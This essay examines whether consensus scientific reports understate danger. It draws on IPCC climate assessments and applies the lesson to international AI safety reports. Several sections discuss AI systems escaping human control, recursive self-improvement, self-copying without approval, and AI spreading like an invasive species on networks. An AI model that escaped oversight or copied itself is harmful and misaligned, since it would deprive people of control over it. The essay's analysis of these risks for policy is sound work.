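Scientists have also been attacked for false alarms. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole formed. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases until the agency had a complete story. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable attack by environmentalists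 on scientists for being too cautious.

Scientists seem to have this habit even when nobody outside science has a stake. In the 1980s some geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and one opponent wrote that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for familiar causes. If a habit like this explains mild reports, consensus is not the main cause, because individual scientists would also understate dangers in their own papers and a panel that voted by simple majority would have the same bias.

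It is harder to say which claims about AI count as dramatic. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI note that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. After several such surprises, rapid progress is the conventional forecast, so it would be more dramatic to predict a plateau. A dislike of drama might therefore do little to weaken the members' claims about capabilities but still weaken their claims about human extinction, which has no precedent.

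A dislike of drama should weaken hopeful claims as well as alarming ones. Yet in their executive summary, the members call AI's potential benefits "enormous" and the risks of unchecked deployment "considerable". This is slight evidence, since it rests on two adjectives and the members also use "catastrophic" further down, but it suggests that strong language about benefits met no more resistance than strong language about risks.

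### The sea-level range of 2007

The most discussed example of understatement is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by 2100, mostly because water expands as it warms and because mountain glaciers are melting. The range did not include the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea faster and faster.

Their computer models could not reproduce such a process, but satellites had already recorded parts of it. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in under five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the ocean. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, though this would take centuries or longer.

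Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist who has written for several IPCC reports, objected to the omission with three colleagues that September. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that emphasizing consensus directs attention to the expected outcome, which then becomes an anchor in policymakers' minds. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that governments had by then accepted the basic science and needed to know about the extreme possibilities.

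In the passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change: the limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and his colleagues point out that the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range of 9 to 88 centimetres and had a lower upper limit. A reader comparing the two summaries would have concluded that scientists had become more certain, when they had just discovered that they understood the ice sheets less well than they thought. Oppenheimer and his colleagues also note that the 2001 summary included a figure for West Antarctica's long-term contribution, whereas the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica.

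Brysse and colleagues used interviews and published papers to reconstruct the other options the IPCC had for its 2007 range. The IPCC could have used the ice-sheet models and attached a warning, collected rough estimates made by simpler methods, or called its range a probable lower limit. Instead, it calculated the parts it understood, added a small amount for the ice flow that researchers had already observed, and assumed that this flow would stay nearly constant for a century.

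A 2008 letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, called several statements by Oppenheimer and colleagues misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC's summary did warn that the range excluded the full effects of changes in ice flow and that a larger rise was possible. Several of its authors later told interviewers they had made the best judgement they could with the information available.

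The rough estimates had not gone through peer review, and some missed the IPCC's deadline. A rule about which evidence counts could therefore have led to the same omission even if every author privately expected a higher rise and nobody objected to saying so. The AI Safety Report has a similar rule. Its writers stop collecting evidence about two months before publication.

Later reports further weaken the case against consensus. In 2013 the IPCC raised the top of its range for sea-level rise to nearly a metre. In 2021 it stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and governments approved that sentence in their line-by-line review. The procedure had not changed, but researchers had found better ways to estimate what the ice might do. Still, the warning came fourteen years too late for anyone who had designed a sea wall from the 2007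 figures.

A summary can also mislead planners even if nobody has weakened it. Suppose nine experts expect the sea level to rise by half a metre, one expects 2 metres, and damage grows with the square of the rise. A planner who relies on the typical estimate will prepare for 0.5² = 0.25 units of damage. A planner who gives each expert equal weight will prepare for (9 × 0.25 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.625 units, two and a half times as much. All ten experts could truthfully sign "most of us expect half a metre", so a report can leave out the most important possibility even if its authors agree on every word.

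### The wider climate record

Sea level is one case, and critics may have picked it because it fits. Brysse and colleagues looked for a general pattern by reviewing earlier comparisons between IPCC projections and observations. They found more underestimates than overestimates:

- In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year.
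- Arctic sea ice shrank in summer much faster than the climate models had simulated.
- Frozen soil in cold regions contains about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. None of the IPCC's projections at the time included the greenhouse gases that thawing soil would release.

Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, quotes a later check with similar results. Sea level rose by 3.2 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate.

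The review also contains exceptions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, though temperatures since then have roughly matched the projections in later reports. The IPCC's 2007 conclusions about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of ten specialists who reviewed the subject in 2010.

The review's main weakness is that it covers few measurements, several of which appear in more than one comparison. Oppenheimer was also one of its four authors, so it is not independent of his earlier paper. The interviews offer more direct evidence of what scientists privately thought. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said each had given too little emphasis to the more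 extreme possibilities. These are two people's recollections, but they match what the argument predicts.

Brysse and colleagues suspect that the habit is stronger in groups than in individuals. They base this on the sea-level case and call for more research, so it remains a hypothesis.

Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), counted the standard terms for confidence and likelihood in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. The average level of confidence was "medium", and the average likelihood was in the category that starts at 66%. The researchers considered this remarkably conservative, given how firmly the evidence supports the main findings. But a count of cautious words cannot show that the caution was excessive, because "medium confidence" is the right phrase for a claim with middling support.

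In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), Florian Jehn and colleagues searched the text of the reports for mentions of different temperatures. They found that the reports increasingly covered warming of 2°C or less and gave relatively little attention to 3°C or more. One innocent explanation is that governments set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C in the Paris Agreement and wanted to know about those. Policymakers would still learn less about the worst cases, even if every sentence they read was accurate.

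#### Evidence on the other side

The IPCC's best-known mistake exaggerated a danger. Its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change said that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if they kept melting at the current rate. No peer-reviewed study supported the date, which came from a report by WWF, the conservation group. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. The sentence was in a long chapter that governments had not approved line by line, and it never appeared in the summary. It is therefore evidence that IPCC authors can exaggerate, but not that exaggerations remain in a text after many people have argued over it.

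A more serious criticism concerns RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions that researchers have used in thousands of studies. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that many scientists presented it as the likely result of doing nothing, although its designers had meant it as an unlikely worst case. The scenario would require the world to burn about five times as much coal by 2100. Because the IPCC reviews published studies, heavy use of RCP8.5 in those studies can make the impacts the IPCC reports look more probable than they are.

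Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that same year that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1%. That is a good record for fifteen years, but it gives little support to the coal boom that RCP8.5 assumes later in the century. The IPCC judged in 2021 that such high emissions had a low likelihood.

The criticism of RCP8.5 and Jehn's finding may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Authors can present impacts under a scenario's name without saying how many degrees of warming it would bring, and a search for temperatures would miss those passages.

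Checks of past temperature projections show no clear tendency to overstate or understate warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007, including the IPCC's, with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high, and three were too low. After the paper corrected for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 were consistent.

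Sea-level projections have a good record partly because errors have offset each other. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next thirty years, and the sea rose by about 9. But the report underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, and errors elsewhere partly made up for it.

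The climate record supports the claim that authors tend to underestimate or leave out processes they can't model, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but not the broader claim that consensus reports understate danger in general. A catastrophic loss of control over AI is more like these processes than like average warming, because researchers have no model of it that they trust, and what they can measure in a laboratory may not tell them how a much more capable system would behave. The resemblance is a reason for concern about the AI reports, although climate scientists have satellite records of ice loss and AI researchers have no comparable record of a loss of control beginning.

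### The same scientists inside and outside the process

If the consensus process weakens what experts write, the same people should write more strongly outside it. Two documents from May 2024 allow a comparison. The UK government published the interim report on 17 May, and *Science* released the paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others three days later. Bengio chaired the interim report, and Sören Mindermann, who is named last on the *Science* paper, led the report's scientific work.

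The interim report's contributors called loss of control highly contentious. Three days later, in *Science*, Bengio, Mindermann and their co-authors warned of human extinction in their own voice, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Nothing important happened in those three days, so new evidence cannot explain the difference.

Only the *Science* paper was written to persuade governments, though, so the documents could differ in this way even if the report's findings had not been softened.

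The UN report's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, made personal statements in the United Nations press release that were stronger than anything in the text. They had the same evidence as the other 38 members, so their statements are fairly direct evidence that the text was milder than their own views. The other members may have thought the text too strong, or just right.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio, Hinton and Mindermann co-signed, is a later example. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement so fast that it compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether it would happen depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of the total research effort makes AI software 2^*r* times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2^*r* times as many automated researchers.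 Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1, because in that case the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

The paper cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If all AI research were automated, *r* stayed at these levels and no other obstacles arose, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

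Chan and colleagues conclude that people could lose control of superhuman AI systems, with consequences that could include, "at the extreme", human extinction. They want governments to treat preparation as an urgent priority. In the 2026 AI Safety Report, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues mention acceleration through automated research only as one of three plausible courses up to 2030, alongside a slowdown and steady progress.

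The contrast could also have causes other than the process, since Chan and colleagues set out to recommend policies and had newer evidence. They cite a report from Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The AI Safety Report's writers and the UN AI Panel had finished before the August figure was available.

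Comparing the paper with the UN report also means comparing two mostly different groups of people. Six of the 22 people who signed the paper had contributed to the 2026 AI Safety Report as chair, writers or advisers, but only Bengio sits on the UN AI Panel.

The three texts differ less in substance than in tone. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say they lack data on several possible bottlenecks, such as how much computing power experiments need. When they mention extinction, they cite both the *Science* paper and the AI Safety Report. Extinction appears as a possibility in all three texts, but only as a disputed view in the AI Safety Report.

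These comparisons also reveal a problem with blaming the need for agreement. Authors can take their names off a joint paper they reject, so everyone listed has approved the published text. That condition is stricter than the UN AI Panel's broad consensus, yet it produced stronger warnings. The authors had chosen to work together and already agreed on most of what they wanted to say. If 60% of AI researchers accepted a warning, the chance that 25 picked at random would all accept it would be about three in a million, so unanimity among 25 volunteers mostly reflects who volunteered.

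### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, are evidence that a group doesn't need milder language just because its members come from rival countries. Bengio convened the first meeting, in England in October 2023, with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Russell, Yao and Zhang were also senior advisers on the 2026 AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues.

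In Beijing in March 2024, the participants compared the situation to the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avert a nuclear catastrophe. They proposed several red lines, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they warned that losing control of AI systems or using them maliciously could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and they urged countries to prepare for emergencies together. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

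| Text | Who had to accept it | How they came together | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | The chair, after taking advice | Through a government process | Experts disagree |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | All 25 authors | By choice | Could end in extinction |
| Venice statement, September 2024 | Its signatories | By invitation | Could be catastrophic for all humanity |
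| UN report, July 2026 | Broad consensus among 40 members | The Secretary-General proposed them and states appointed them | A growing risk; no mention of extinction |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | All 22 authors | By choice | Could, at the extreme, end in extinction |

The dialogues mostly brought together scientists who already took extreme risks seriously and had no duty to represent colleagues who did not. The participants differed more in nationality than in their views of AI. Members of the UN AI Panel differ in nationality, views of AI and academic discipline. This fits Ressa's remark that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the Panel's work.

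The choice of members therefore matters at least as much as the voting rule. A Secretary-General could seek a bolder report by recommending forty people like those who met in Venice, or a milder one by recommending forty who think like Narayanan. Either group might agree easily, but a government would learn little from that agreement about what experts in general believe.

### Thin evidence or softened wording

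The simplest rival explanation is that the reports are cautious because there is little evidence about extreme outcomes. Even authors who were free to choose their own words, such as Chan and colleagues, say that important data are missing. On this view, guarded statements about loss of control are accurate because anything bolder would be a guess.

Some of the mildness also comes from delay. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa told reporters in July that the UN report's figures ran through May, which already felt like a while ago. If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the true figure will be three to eight times the published one after a year, about when the next report is due. The published figure would then be too low even if the members had been frank.

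Several observations could show whether the need for agreement softens the text or the evidence is simply thin:

| What to look at | If agreement softens the text | If the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Members' anonymous estimates before drafting | More severe than the text | About as uncertain as the text |
| Early drafts | Stronger than the final version, although no new evidence appeared | About as strong as the final version |
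| Changes after new evidence | Members change their minds well before the wording changes | The wording changes when the members do |
| Reassuring claims | They pass on weaker evidence than alarming claims | They need equally strong evidence |
| Errors that emerge later | Mostly on the mild side | On both sides |

Anonymous estimates would be the most useful evidence, because they would show directly whether the text is milder than its authors' views. Neither AI series has published any on loss of control. A pattern in later errors will take longer to appear, and the most severe claim may never be tested this way, because a report that ignored a 5% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years would probably still look correct in 2036.

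Researchers can learn more from smaller predictions that can be checked within a year or two, for example about how long AI agents can work unaided or whether criminals will use AI in a particular kind of attack. Those predictions would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. No result could contradict Bengio and colleagues' statement that progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate by 2030.

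The evidence so far suggests that most of the hedging reflects uncertainty about the risks rather than the need for consensus. The UN AI Panel's members wrote more bluntly in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, than they had in July, although the membership and the need for agreement had not changed. The AI Safety Report also supports this, because it hedges more heavily on loss of control even though its chair has the final say.

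But thin evidence does not explain why the UN AI Panel didn't mention extinction or include loss of control in its list of evidence gaps. Experts who know little about a possible catastrophe can say so in a sentence, as the AI Safety Report did.

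## Ways to report disagreement

A panel that cannot agree on a claim can still show readers what the disagreement is about and how large it is. Scientists in other fields have developed several ways to do this. To make them easier to compare, the examples below all use the same claim, that AI systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results, within ten years. Experts can dispute almost every part of it, including how likely an escape is, how much damage would count as catastrophic, and whether ten years is long enough. The estimates in the examples are invented.

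### Calibrated language

IPCC authors rate their *confidence* in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how far it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use a *likelihood* scale that gives ordinary words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
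| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In this language, the claim might become:

> A catastrophic loss of control over AI by 2036 is very unlikely (low confidence, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree).

The reader learns that the authors put the chance below 10% but have little confidence in that estimate. IPCC authors would probably leave out the likelihood term, because they normally use one only when their confidence is high. They could still publish the claim, because their guidance allows low-confidence findings on subjects of major concern if they explain why they are including them.

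A term like "very unlikely" can also sound more reassuring than it should. It covers a 5% chance, and few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. In the largest survey of AI researchers, 5% was the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from AI.

The terms are less exact than the table suggests. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. It concludes that a term indicates only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. Researchers have no accepted method for assessing the likelihood of a loss of control over AI, so a term applied to it would reflect little more than the members' judgement.

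Readers also misjudge probability terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues published an experiment in which members of the public read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the terms were meant to convey. Their estimates differed considerably from the official meanings, even when they could look these up. The team later repeated the test with 25 groups in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were again closer to 50% than the official meanings, but readers did better when the numbers appeared next to the words.

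Budescu told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that "the danger is that the message of the IPCC would be diluted". He was thinking of outcomes that the IPCC considers likely. With an unlikely catastrophe, the effect is the opposite, because a reader who reads "very unlikely" as closer to 50% will be more alarmed than the authors meant. According to *Lost in Translation?*, a study of how people interpret the IPCC's terms, people also read a higher probability into the same phrase when the outcome is not neutral. The IPCC publishes in six languages, and little research has tested whether the translated terms mean the same.

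Writers also use probability words inconsistently. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people heard that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria and then put the chance into words. They tended to call it "somewhat unlikely" if the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if it was Honolulu. Two panel members who both estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe might similarly choose different words if one compares AI to nuclear weapons and the other compares it to electricity.

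Even a numerical range can hide a dispute. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* gives the example of a probability "between .1 and .9". All the experts may think the true figure could be anywhere in the range, or some may be sure it is 0.1 and others that it is 0.9. More research might help in either case, but a government would want to know whether the experts were unsure or disagreed.

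### Scenarios and forecasts

Scenarios let experts agree on what would follow from an assumption without agreeing on the assumption. Bengio and colleagues included four, which the OECD developed, in the 2026 AI Safety Report:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
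| Progress slows | Useful assistants that cannot reliably learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on computers | Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in intellectual work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

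Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but do not say how likely each is. They also do not estimate the chance of a loss of control in each one. If they did, the claim might read:

> If AI progress accelerates, the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2036 is about 10%. Otherwise it is about 0.1%.

A member who puts the chance of acceleration at 50% would estimate the overall risk at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 5%. A member who puts it at 5% would estimate about 0.6%. Both can sign the two sentences even though their overall estimates differ by a factor of about eight. A reader can see that they disagree about the speed of progress but agree about what fast progress would bring.

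Real members may disagree about the second point too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to find ways to limit capable AI systems, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that those methods will fail. A scenario can also mislead because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the story less probable.

Forecasts attach numbers and dates to checkable events. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The experts were evidently too cautious, since the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on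 the set's hardest tier.

Forecasts can also help show what people disagree about. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. Bengio and colleagues report that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect disagreement about whether AI systems will become that capable.

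### Structured expert elicitation

When researchers have no reliable model, they can question experts individually and combine the answers by a fixed rule. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk specialist Willy Aspinall used this approach, known as *structured expert elicitation*, to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea, the part that the IPCC had largely left out of its 2007 range. The method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, works roughly like this:

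1. The organisers define a quantity exactly, such as how much Greenland's ice will add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by a certain amount.
2. They also write calibration questions from the same field, to which they know the answers and the experts do not.
3. For each question, an expert gives a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
4. The organisers score each expert on how often the range contains the truth and how narrow it is.
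5. The experts answer the real questions in the same way. They can discuss the evidence first, but they do not have to agree.
6. The organisers combine the answers, giving more weight to the experts who scored well.

The scoring identifies overconfident experts. With ten calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the true values. Such an expert has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of capturing four or fewer, so the organisers could safely give very little weight to anyone with that score.

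In *An expert judgement assessment of the future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall reported a median contribution of 29 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84. In 2019 they published a larger study, with 22 experts, together with Cooke, Michael Oppenheimer and Robert Kopp. For a world 5°C warmer, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Elicitation thus gave governments a worst-case figure long before any model could produce one, and the IPCC drew partly on the 2019 study when it said in 2021 that nobody could rule out a total rise approaching 2 metres.

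For AI, a panel could publish a result like this:

> Forty members answered separately. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2036 ranged from almost 0 to 50%. Half of the estimates were between 0.5% and 10%, and the median was 3%.

Readers learn more about the members' views from this version than from any of the others. They can distinguish a panel that agrees on 3% from one split between almost nothing and 50%. Members who give their estimates anonymously also have little reason to soften them. However, readers still don't learn why the members disagree, and many newspapers would print only the median, which would make it look more solid than it is.

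Experts are harder to calibrate on AI than on ice sheets. A panel could test them on recent AI test scores or the number of cyberattacks, but someone who predicts test scores well may know little about whether people could stop a rogue system. If an expert had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, for example, their judgments would count for less in the final answer even if they understood computer security better than anyone else.

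The closest attempt so far is *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a study of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuading each other, but their estimates barely converged. A panel with a month to write its report should not expect discussion to close such a gap, but it could at least publish the gap's size.

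### Minority statements

Members who reject a conclusion can explain why in the report itself. The claim might then appear as follows:

> The panel considers a catastrophic loss of control by 2036 possible. Six members consider it a serious prospect, because companies are expanding AI agents' access faster than they are improving safeguards. Four would have left this paragraph out, because no system has come close to the abilities that such a loss of control would require.

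Written dissents tell readers how many members disagree, in which direction and why, which they could not learn from a range of probabilities. Readers learn less about the other thirty members, who may disagree among themselves but not strongly enough to write a dissent.

Radiation research offers a precedent. The American geneticists who recommended a dose limit in 1956 presented a united view, but a later committee of the National Academy of Sciences published its disagreements. Its 1980 report on low doses of radiation contained a majority estimate of the cancer risk and two dissents. The committee's chairman, Edward Radford, thought the estimate was too low, and Harald Rossi, a physicist, thought it was too high. The two dissents showed readers that expert opinion extended both above and below the majority's figure.

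The AI Safety Report has printed a dissent too. In his foreword to the UK government's interim report of 2024, Bengio wrote that the writers had tried to handle disagreement with "intellectual honesty", and the report ends with a section called "Differing views". Ireland's representative objected there that the general tone was "excessively negative". The objection was useful because it showed that at least one adviser thought the report too gloomy when others thought it too guarded, but readers can't tell from an objection to the tone which findings to doubt. The 2026 edition has no section for differing views.

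The UN AI Panel's members could only accept or reject the whole text. If they could object to individual findings, they would probably dissent more often, and the other members would have to decide how much space to give each dissent.

### Separate reports by separate bodies

Another possibility is to let different bodies write different reports. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single organisation could be fast, rigorous, independent and acceptable to every government. Based on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2024, they proposed two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering many benefits and risks and involving governments closely, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only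 the risks of advanced AI.

Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep governments away from the disputed forecasts in particular. They warned that political interests could dilute a report most easily where there was great uncertainty, for example when authors had to say how likely a future scenario was. The two reports might therefore treat the claim differently:

> *UN report:* Governments and scientists agree that people must be able to stop any AI system they deploy.
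>
> *Independent report:* If progress accelerates, we estimate a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2036.

A minister would get a frank estimate from the independent report and a principle that other governments had accepted from the UN report. The drawback is that nobody has to reconcile the two, so a government that disliked the estimate could say it followed the UN report, while a government that wanted faster action could cite the independent report. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two bodies share some experts and sign a formal agreement, but warned that pressure to harmonise the findings could compromise the independent report.

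They could not find an ideal host for the independent report. They thought the network of national AI safety institutes included too few countries, most of them wealthy, and that the OECD was competent but known as a rich nations' club. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more independent and inclusive but often depended on funding for single projects.

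The AI Safety Report has continued much as the plan proposed, though without a new host. The UN, however, did not copy the IPCC. According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), Costa Rica and Spain led "an arduous process" in which states negotiated the terms of its Panel. Those terms gave states no power to approve the Panel's text.

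Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientific process at the UN. They feared that it would dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN AI Panel omitted extinction but wrote boldly about loss of control, so the content was only partly diluted. The concern about legitimacy looks better founded, since no government has committed itself to the Panel's findings.

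### Agreeing on research instead of risk

Experts who disagree about how large a risk is may still agree on what they need to find out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda published in July after a meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Its aim was to bring together "points of broad consensus", and research on AI policy was out of scope.

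On this approach, the claim turns into a task:

> Researchers should find out whether AI systems could escape human control. They need tests that work even on systems that can detect when they are being tested, and clear thresholds at which developers must act.

Nobody has to state a probability to support research on better tests. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both want it, and so can competing companies. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information because a crash hurts both. Unlike a choice of wording, the research might eventually settle the dispute.

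But readers learn little from the agenda about how worried to be. It treats loss of control as worth studying, which implies that the chance is not zero, but most dangers worth studying turn out to be manageable. An agenda can also delay a decision, because a government can always fund another study. And although the agenda makes no claim about risk, it does recommend more money for safety research. The UN AI Panel's mandate might make such a recommendation difficult, although the panel can list open questions.

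The paper does make some contested claims. It calls assessing the risk of losing control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", yet it also reports "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon behave like invasive species on computer networks. The steering committee included all four conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and as with those meetings, the agreement is weaker evidence of what experts who did not attend think.

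### Whether candour costs trust

Panels may avoid all these formats because they fear that readers will stop trusting experts who admit doubt. Experiments suggest that the effect on trust depends on what the experts admit.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether people trust a number less when told it is uncertain. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement in words that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a statement in words reduced it more. If the result applies to AI, a panel that writes "between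 0.5% and 10%" would lose less trust than one that writes "there is considerable uncertainty".

Lauren Howe and colleagues also found, in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), that Americans trusted scientists more when they gave a best and a worst case along with their main prediction of sea-level rise. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storms could make the effects worse in ways nobody could fully predict. An honest statement about losing control of AI would need a similar caveat.

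Readers seem to respond worse to disagreement among experts than to a numerical range. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a modest amount of dissent among scientists made Americans less willing to support environmental policies. In a 2020 review of dozens of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that numerical ranges usually had neutral or positive effects on readers, whereas conflict between experts often had negative ones.

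However, lower support for a policy is not always a bad result. If a fifth of the relevant experts doubt that a measure is needed, a citizen who hears this and supports it less is responding sensibly. The experiments show that hearing about dissent changes people's minds, but not that it misleads them.

Hiding doubt can also reduce trust later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed British participants an announcement that described a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness either with certainty or with open uncertainty. They then read that the vaccine was less effective than the announcement had suggested. Trust in the vaccine fell among participants who had read the certain version, but not among those given the uncertain one. AI researchers are surprised often enough for this to matter. A panel that reported a firm consensus on what AI agents could not do would have looked foolish after the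 Hugging Face breach.

All these studies tested members of the public, mostly in Britain and the United States, on subjects other than AI. Ministers have advisers who can explain a range, but ministers may also have stronger reasons than the public to misuse it.

### The case against showing dissent

The most practical objection to printing a panel's dissent is that interested parties will exploit it, as American officials exploited the claims of climate sceptics around 1990. A company that wanted to release a risky AI model could quote four dissenting members of a UN panel, who would have more authority than ordinary critics. Campaigners who wanted to ban a harmless product could quote dissenters on the other side.

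Printed dissent also gives outliers too much weight. If one member of a forty-person panel writes a paragraph of dissent and the panel answers with another, that member gets half the space. Stating how many members hold each view does not fully correct this. In a 2016 study of false balance, Derek Koehler told participants exactly how many experts were on each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from each side found it harder to distinguish the questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were split.

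Finally, a government that receives several views can choose the one it prefers and claim scientific support for it. An international assessment is mainly meant to give states a common starting point, and they may lose that starting point if each can cite its own paragraph. Members might also try less hard to agree if they know they can write a dissent instead.

### Stirling's case for plural advice

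Andy Stirling, a British science policy researcher, took the opposite view in *Keep it complex* (2010), an article in *Nature*. He argued that experts should resist pressure to give a single, definitive answer when knowledge is incomplete. He recommended that they instead offer "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and explains the assumptions, values or circumstances each depends on.

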